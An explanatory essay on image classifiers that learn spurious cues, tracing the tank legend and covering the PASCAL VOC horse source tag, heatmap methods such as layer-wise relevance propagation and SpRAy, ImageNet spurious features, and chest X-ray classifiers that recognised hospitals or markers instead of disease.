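The best-known story of this kind has no documented experiment behind it. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classifies another 100 photographs perfectly. On the Pentagon's own photographs, the network does no better than guessing. Eventually somebody notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

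Branwen collected about twenty versions of the story. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it in 1992 with the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, and others later swapped the weather. In a 2012 beginner's guide to AI, the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had developed differently. A 2002 university lecture set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with unmanned tanks that fired wildly on overcast days, and one man remembered hearing it told about pigeons in 1984.

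These can't all be accurate, but people garble true stories as well as false ones. The lack of a source is a stronger reason to doubt the story. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, found that Hubert Dreyfus called it a "legend" in the 1992 article, then dropped the word from a nearly identical passage in a book of the same year, and cited no source in either. Kaufman thought it likely that someone had made the story up, partly because nobody from such a project had ever corrected the record. But he had assumed that it could only have happened in the 1980s, a point he withdrew in 2017 when a reader sent him a much older paper.

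### Philco's tanks and Fredkin's question

That paper was *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), by Kanal and Randall of the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. They used a two-level classifier to find targets in aerial photographs. It first made small decisions about local areas of the picture, then based its overall decision on them. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had recognised tanks well enough that the Army agency sponsoring the work classified the final reports. He and his colleagues could not publish the results, and the funding they had expected went to a group with a different approach.

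Branwen, who quotes this recollection, found no mention of a failure in it or in the 1964 paper. He also doubts that the system could have gone by brightness. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step called the Laplacian, which in a simple form replaces each pixel *p* with the difference between it and the average of its four neighbours:

L = p − (a + b + c + d) / 4

If a sunnier day adds the same amount to every pixel, that amount cancels out and *L* stays the same. A network that received only these differences could not have measured the overall brightness.

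This is a good argument against versions, such as Minsky's, in which the network measured the total light. It is weaker against the Dreyfus version, in which the network detected shadows, because shadows have sharp edges that survive the subtraction. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting, which would remove the shadow cue too, but he found the paper's description of the method hard to follow.

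The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered another possible origin in a 2013 email. He wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim in the email that anyone had checked.

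Branwen theorizes that the speaker was presenting Kanal and Randall's work, and that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until it was accepted as fact. Secrecy would have kept the researchers from replying. Later tellers would have had to invent how the Army found out, which could explain why that part varies so much. This is plausible, but Fredkin did not name the speaker. He also remembered a "random net", whereas Kanal said his group had set its weights by statistical methods, so the talk may have been about another project.

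### What would show that it happened

More retellings of the tank story would add almost no evidence that it happened. A good story spreads whether or not it is true, and twenty people who repeat the same source provide no more evidence than that source alone. A report from the time would be much better evidence if it named the project, recorded when and in what weather the photographs were taken, and showed that the classifier scored well on held-out photographs but poorly on new ones.

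Even that would not establish the cause, since the new photographs might also have differed in distance or terrain. The report would also have to describe a test of the weather itself, for example by photographing both tanks and empty forest in sun and cloud, then checking whether the network's answers depended on the tanks or the sky. Without a report, an account from someone who worked on the project would help, especially if a colleague who had not discussed it with them remembered the same thing.

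Nobody has found such a record, and how much that proves depends on how likely one would be to survive and come to light. If a real failure had a 50% chance of leaving a record that researchers could find by now, finding none halves the odds that it happened. The odds would fall by less if secrecy made such a record much less likely to surface.

Branwen argues that half a century is long enough for other military projects to have left traces, but *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) gives some reason for caution. O'Connor searched declassified CIA files and found that the US government's centre for interpreting spy photographs had tried from 1963 to 1966 to turn the perceptron, an early neural network, into a practical tool. Nobody had published a record of this work before. A contract from January 1966 describes several other target-recognition systems, including one for the Army called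 the Tactical Target Recognizer, as having serious deficiencies, but does not mention the weather.

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a technical report from the same files, describes a classifier trained on aerial pictures of tanks, aircraft, bridges and various backgrounds, some of them covered in snow. The engineers wanted to know whether it still worked when they turned or shifted a picture. Testing on new pictures was more complicated, so most of their experiments reused the training pictures in new positions. Those experiments could not have revealed whether the classifier had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, because turning or shifting a picture does not change the weather in it. A mistake like the one in the story could therefore have gone unnoticed at the time, although nothing in the report suggests that one occurred.

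Branwen concludes that the story is definitely not real as people usually tell it. That is a little too strong, because so much of the work in that period was secret, but there is no good reason to believe the story and no need to rely on it. Branwen thinks that modern training makes such failures less likely, but he lists several real ones. In a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs, one entrant's classifier did very well at first and then failed on the competition's own test pictures. One could predict the kind of fish from the boat on which the picture was taken.

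The nearest real equivalent to the tanks is a project that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described as his own mistake. His group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, sorted into boxes by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that varied from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

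Dietterich gave no accuracy figures, but he described the problem first-hand, explaining how the cue got into the photographs and how his group found it. He advised randomising even without knowing what might go wrong. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have been spread over all 54 classes and would have been almost useless for identifying the insect.

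## Horse photographs recognised by a source tag

Dietterich's group took its own insect photographs, so it could work out where the bubbles came from, but most researchers train on pictures that somebody else collected. PASCAL VOC 2007 was a popular public benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs came from the same online picture library and carried a small copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left. Researchers used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag.

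Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on these photographs. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edges in many small patches, summarises the measurements statistically, and adds up the weighted results. For a tagged photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the corner with the tag.

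The researchers then edited the tag out. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The test scores did not reveal this. The benchmark uses average precision, which is calculated from a classifier's ranking of the pictures. At each horse in the ranking, you note what share of the pictures so far are horses, then average those shares. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the neural network 81.60%. The network was clearly better over all 20 classes, with 72.12% against 59.99%, but on horses alone the two classifiers looked about equally good.

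But the tag can't account for the whole 80%. Suppose 1,000 test pictures include 50 horses, ten of them tagged. A program that ranked the tagged pictures first and the rest at random would have an average precision of only about 26%. The classifier must have had other ways of recognising the untagged horses. One was to detect the hurdles at horse shows, where many of the photographs were taken.

The classifier used similar shortcuts for other classes. It recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and boats that hid some of the water counted against the label "boat". When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

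They suggest two reasons why the neural network did better. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for different parts of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something in the bottom left corner matters. The network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, whose categories include "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. Since the two classifiers differed in both design and training data, the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

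### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives 1907 as the date of the discovery that the horse Clever Hans was reading his examiner's body language. Asking Hans more sums in the same way could not have revealed this, because an examiner who knows the answer can always give it away. A test has to change the cue while keeping the sum the same, for example by using an examiner who doesn't know the answer.

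Anders and colleagues distinguish Clever Hans cues from backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a pattern to training pictures and giving them false labels. In those pictures, only the pattern predicts the label, so the classifier learns to rely on it regardless of what else a picture shows. A Clever Hans cue nearly always appears beside genuine evidence, such as a horse, so it tends to influence the classifier less and be harder to find.

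### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Unlike LIME, which only needs to run the classifier on altered pictures, this method uses the classifier's internal calculations. It starts from the score for a label, such as "horse", and divides that score among the pixels so that the shares add up to it:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

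Here *f*(*x*) is the score for picture *x*, and *R*₁ is the relevance of the first of its *d* pixels. A pixel counts towards the label if its relevance is positive and against it if negative.

The division works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

In this formula, *z*_ij is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, so the fraction is unit *i*'s share of the total contribution to unit *j*.

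Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, with 8 coming from one unit in the middle of the network and 2 from another. The first unit got three quarters of its input from the tag and a quarter from the horse, so it passes 6 back to the tag and 2 to the horse. The second got half its input from the horse and half from the grass, so it passes 1 to each. The tag ends up with 6, the horse with 3 and the grass with 1, which add up to the original 10.

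The sum rule makes a heatmap easy to read but doesn't guarantee that it is right. Giving every pixel an equal share of the score would also satisfy the rule, but wouldn't show which pixels mattered. The method has several variants that divide the relevance differently, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for the two classifiers. In the last step for the Fisher vector classifier, they divided relevance equally among the pixels of each small patch, which is why its heatmaps are coarser.

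### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

A person still has to check the heatmaps, and may well miss an unusual one after seeing fifty sensible ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups so that a person only needs to inspect a few from each group.

SpRAy first shrinks every heatmap to the same small size, 20 by 20 in this study. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which produces a network of links, and then looks for clusters in that network. To do this it builds a matrix:

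L = D − W

*W* records which heatmaps are linked, and *D* records how many links each one has. The eigenvalues of *L*, numbers that summarise its structure, show how many groups the heatmaps form. If there are four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

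For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in wide photographs

The tag appears twice because its position depends on the photograph's shape. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it suits a cue that stays in one corner and would probably work less well for a cue that moves around, such as a logo on a rider's jacket.

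Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to rely on more sensible evidence than the other classifier. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had scaled each photograph to fit and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips above and below. A small cluster of heatmaps showed that the network was using these strips as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

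The researchers checked the finding by filling the padding strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips raised the aeroplane score, more so above and below the picture than at its sides. The network did not depend mainly on the padding, since it also recognised the aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding to the original photographs while preparing them for training.

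### Why altering the picture is stronger evidence

A heatmap estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer, and different methods may give different estimates. Adding or removing the tag tests the classifier directly. If two pictures differ only in the tag and the classifier gives different answers, the tag must have caused the difference.

Sorting existing pictures by whether they contain the cue is less reliable than editing the cue out, because the pictures also differ in other ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues split the test horses into those with and without hurdles, and both classifiers seemed to do better when there was a hurdle. But photographers often take jumping horses from the front, which makes the animal's outline tall and narrow. The heatmaps suggested that the neural network was using the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, and that only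 the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdle.

Cutting out a tag can leave a smudge, which may itself lower the classifier's score for a horse. The Ferrari picture helps rule out this explanation, because damaging a picture of a car is unlikely to make it look like a horse. The meadow may have contributed, since horses often stand on grass, but the classifier did not detect a horse in the same meadow without the tag.

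These edits involved only a few pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. They found that the tag hardly affected the neural network. Together with the edits, the gap between tagged and untagged horses is strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag across the horse class.

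Someone still has to suspect a cue before editing it, and here people suspected the source tag because of the heatmap. How well this works in general depends on whether people can use heatmaps to notice cues they haven't already thought of.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by adding one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty.

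The researchers first confirmed that each faulty classifier used its cue. They added the cue to pictures that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the class that the cue marked. They called a classifier faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then scored four kinds of heatmap on their similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, where 1 is a perfect match and anything over 0.75 is high. When faulty classifiers saw hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a user who suspected the tag could find support in them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

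The false alarms are more worrying. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag for classifiers that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of heatmap had an average score of 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it. Anyone who saw a highlighted tag in one of these heatmaps would have learned almost nothing about whether the classifier used it.

To test whether heatmaps reveal a cue the user does not know about, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of faulty and sound classifiers on pictures without the cue. They concluded that the methods did not reveal the fault, though their figures are a little more mixed. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the two sets of heatmaps did differ. But a user with only one classifier has nothing to compare it with, and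 a difference in the heatmaps would not show that a tag was to blame.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some had been warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
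|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw explanations rated the faulty classifier one point lower than those who saw none, but they did not reject it. Only people who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. These scores measure how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the user specifies in advance, such as stripes, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought to specify.

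This result is much less encouraging than the wolf experiment, in which nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. But it does not directly contradict the horse study, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test layer-wise relevance propagation or SpRAy. Their heatmap test for unknown cues also used only pictures without the cue, whereas a SpRAy analysis of all the horse pictures would have included the tagged ones.

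Anders and colleagues had already described much of the problem in 2020. They argued that methods that test for named concepts can only find what the investigator expects, and that reading heatmaps one at a time depends on the investigator's keen eye and patience. To address this, they extended SpRAy to collections as large as ImageNet. The investigator then needs less patience, but still has to recognise that a cluster is suspicious, and sorting heatmaps does not correct false ones.

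### Removing a cue inside the network

More recent work suggests another reason to be careful with heatmaps. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, investigated what happens to a cue's influence as a picture passes through a network's layers. They ran each classifier on a picture with the cue and on a matching one without it. At one layer at a time, they took the numbers at the cue's location from the second run and put them into the first. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

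W = (score with cue − score after the swap) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose a bird's score for "waterbird" is 8 with water behind it and 5 without. If the swap reduces the score to 5.3, *W* is 0.9, meaning the swap has removed nearly all the water's effect. If the score only falls to 7.7, *W* is 0.1.

Swaps worked only early in the network. In 86% to 93% of the combinations of picture and cue, *W* fell to a low value, typically about 60% of the way through the network, and stayed low for several layers. By then, the cue had affected numbers at other locations, so replacing the numbers at the cue's original location no longer undid its effect.

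Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal from the picture itself lowered the score, so their results don't suggest that a tag goes on working after someone has cut it out of a photograph. The paper's subtitle, which has classifiers that "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misunderstand on this point. Some of the effect follows from how the networks are built. One of the two designs they tested, the vision transformer, normally takes its output from a separate summary unit that the swap leaves alone, so swaps in the last layers are bound to fail. Those failures are therefore less informative than how early the change happens.

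A location that a heatmap highlights in a late layer may therefore contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so the classifier did not necessarily use the pixels at that location.

### A search through ImageNet

The horse tag and the blue strips came from one fairly small benchmark. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes of the standard version of ImageNet for cues strong enough to trigger a label when the object was missing. They checked many of these cues on real photographs.

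They began with the numbers in the last layer before the network's answer, of which there are 2,048. For each class, they used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the training pictures of a class differ from one another. This lets them write the score for class *k* as a sum of contributions from these components:

f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

This method divides a score among patterns that may appear anywhere in the picture, rather than among pixels as layer-wise relevance propagation does. One component for "hummingbird" represented bird feeders. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one was visible in another 15%.

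To see what a component represented, the researchers looked at the training pictures in which it was strongest, along with heatmaps of those pictures. They also had a program adjust a plain grey image to make the component as strong as possible. For the feeder component, this produced a picture of a feeder with no bird. The same procedure produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network, so they used one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input.

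A researcher then examined ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds a class and 13 hours altogether. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

Next they looked for photographs that contained the cue but not the object, mostly in a separate collection of nine million pictures. Four networks labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. No one had edited these photographs, so traces of editing can't explain the mistakes. But the pictures differ from ordinary hummingbird photographs in more than one way, so each is a less exact test than comparing the Ferrari with and without its tag.

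For each of 100 of the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that contain the feature but no member of the class. Their test, Spurious ImageNet, measures how well a network's score for a class separates these photographs from ones that do show the class. The network they had used for the search had an average AUC of 0.63. Three more accurate networks, trained on the same 1,000 classes, had average AUCs between 0.80 and 0.88.

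These figures do not measure how often the networks go wrong in ordinary use. The test included only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had mislabelled, and the network with the 0.63 figure was one of the four. The count of 322 also depends on the criteria. An earlier search had found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it included cues that might not trigger the label by themselves, and it missed the bird feeder.

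The researchers also removed the components they had marked as spurious from a class's score whenever those components raised it. This increased the first network's AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures the network had got right by using a spurious cue. In some test pictures labelled "puck", for example, the puck was not visible after cropping.

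## X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, often appears on a chest X-ray as a pale patch in lung tissue that should look dark. The X-ray also contains traces of the machine that took it, the machine's settings and the hospital's software. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a classifier could recognise the hospital from these traces and use that as evidence of pneumonia.

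Researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana.

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 (1.0%) |

Mount Sinai's rate is so high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the X-ray department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labelled by a looser standard than the other two sets, because the researchers' software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

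The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested each classifier on new X-rays. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training pictures | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

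The classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pictures together, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' pictures separately. The combined AUC can be higher than both because an AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of pictures. Combining the hospitals adds pairs with one picture from each, which are easy for a classifier that recognises the hospital.

### Ranking pictures by hospital alone

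Suppose a program ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray 1 and every NIH X-ray 0. Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia at the two hospitals, 14,515, or 91.5%, came from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 without it, 110,767, or 79.9%, came from NIH. If we randomly pair an X-ray with pneumonia with one without it, we can multiply the hospitals' shares of each group to find how often each combination of hospitals occurs.

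| Picture with pneumonia | Picture without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Program's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

Ties count half, so the program's AUC is

0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran such a program on their test pictures, where the proportions were slightly different. It scored 0.861, which is higher than any of their classifiers scored within a single hospital.

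The classifier scored at most 0.805 on pairs from one hospital, which make up a quarter of the total. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 98% or more of the pairs in the table's top row.

This pattern suggests that the classifier used the hospital as a cue, but doesn't prove it. The classifier trained only on Mount Sinai pictures also had a higher AUC on the combined test (0.862) than at either hospital, and by the same arithmetic it ranked about nine in ten of the top-row pairs correctly. It couldn't have learned that NIH pictures rarely show pneumonia, because it wasn't trained on any. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, so some of the advantage on mixed pairs may be legitimate.

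### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues next trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

One obvious clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. But when the researchers divided 100 NIH pictures into 49 regions each, they found that, on average, each of about 36 regions was enough by itself to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would leave many other clues. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes wrist X-rays on which heatmaps highlighted the printed labels, then highlighted the bones after researchers covered the labels. That is an improvement, but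 bones can also look different from one machine to another.

### Changing only the pneumonia rates

A classifier that could recognise the hospital might not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in each collection but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column shows what the program that ignores the lungs would score, calculated as above.

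| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Classifier, internal test | Classifier, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the classifier did about equally well on internal and external pictures. When the rate at one hospital was nine times the rate at the other (the researchers call this a tenfold difference), the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The gap widened further in the collections where the rates differed most.

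This is much better evidence than the original pattern, because the researchers chose the rates themselves. The internal score also rose when NIH had the higher rate, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai can't explain the result.

The fall at Indiana is less certain than the rise in the internal scores, because Indiana supplied only 39 pictures with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval is 0.548 to 0.752 for the score of 0.650, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the score of 0.732. All four unequal collections led to lower Indiana scores than the equal one, but the tests used the same 39 pictures, so the four results aren't independent.

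The original classifiers did not always do clearly worse elsewhere either. Zech and colleagues compared internal and external scores five times, and the internal score was clearly better in three. The other two comparisons tested the single-hospital classifiers on Indiana's pictures. Both scored lower there than at their own hospitals, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance.

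The classifier trained on both hospitals also had the highest Indiana score of the three, at 0.815. Training on more hospitals may well have helped, even though the classifier had learned a shortcut. But its score of 0.931 on the combined internal test did not carry over to Indiana. When the researchers set the threshold in each test to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined internal test and 77% of those in Indiana.

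### The case for using a hospital's pneumonia rate

Someone could reasonably object that the hospital is useful information. Doctors consider how common a disease is when they interpret a test, and Bayes' rule requires it:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a shadow on an X-ray appears five times as often in people with pneumonia as in people without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, the shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to about 72%. At NIH, the shadow raises the probability from 1.2% to about 6%. A classifier that gave the same probability in both places would be wrong in at least one of them.

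If a hospital plans to use a classifier only on its own patients, and its pneumonia rate is stable, the classifier should take that rate into account. But 0.931 is still the wrong measure of how well it works there, because the rate is the same for all the hospital's patients and can't help rank them. The classifier's AUC is 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Entering the rate as a separate number would also be better than leaving it hidden in the network's weights, because staff could change it during a flu outbreak.

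Zech and colleagues add that a classifier trained and used at one hospital may still rely on such cues. In a test on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network could tell those taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

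Pneumonia was more common in X-rays from the wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%). But most of the X-rays came from the wards, and ranking them by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. The classifier could have used this shortcut, but doing so could hardly have improved its score. A bigger difference in prevalence, such as the one between intensive care and an outpatient clinic, could matter much more.

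Even when a cue like this works, it may not help the doctor, who already knows which ward the patient is on. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example from pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube. A classifier that learned to detect tubes might pass external tests at every hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

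### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups reported that they could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. They had often taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all the others from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers in the same way to find out what the classifiers learned.

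Their Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without the disease. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 X-rays without the disease came from the same region of Spain, and one research team had published both collections. But the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the COVID-19 X-rays came from several hospitals.

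Classifiers trained on Dataset I did very well on new pictures from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II also did well on new pictures from Dataset II and poorly on Dataset I, so taking all the pictures from one region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler networks, but these did no better on the external X-rays. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had no visible signs in their lungs. But the drop remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

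Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows left over from publications, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 so that they looked like the COVID-19 ones, and vice versa. This network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and changed the picture's borders.

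Because heatmaps can mislead, the researchers tested some of these cues by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers between the X-rays of two patients, one with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without it, and divided them by about 280 for the other patient. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds for the patient without COVID-19 by more. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. The researchers edited only a few X-rays, and even a huge rise in the odds may not change the classifier's answer if they started out tiny. But the edits show that the markers and the patient's position affected its output.

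Some of these cues would also help a classifier in an external test. In both datasets, the patient's position differed in a similar way between positive and negative pictures. Networks trained to predict a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, also worked well at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 among the patients at every hospital, a classifier could use sex as a cue without its score dropping. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. This estimate is rough, because the external pictures may have been harder for reasons they didn't test.

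Two later studies trained classifiers on different combinations of sources. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained classifiers to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, after cropping the X-rays to the lungs to remove markers and dates (*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, 2021). Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, 2024).

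| Study | Source of the training pictures | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | COVID-19 from Germany, other pneumonia from NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Both from one region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Harkness and colleagues | Both from a British database | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds, 0.59 to 0.71 in Granada |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the classifier had probably learned cues that were associated with the opposite disease in the new pictures. The perfect internal score was also a warning sign, since Ben Ahmed and colleagues think it unlikely that any program could separate the two diseases perfectly from the lungs alone. They also note that several earlier studies had compared adults with COVID-19 to children aged one to five with pneumonia. A classifier could have told those two groups apart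 by lung size.

The British classifiers had much lower internal scores, but did about as well in Leeds, which had supplied none of the training pictures. Their modest scores are probably closer to what X-rays can show. They scored lower in Granada, but part of that drop may come from differences in labelling. The Spanish hospital counted a picture as positive only if a positive laboratory test fell within 24 hours of it, whereas Harkness and colleagues had allowed tests from 14 days before the picture to 28 days after.

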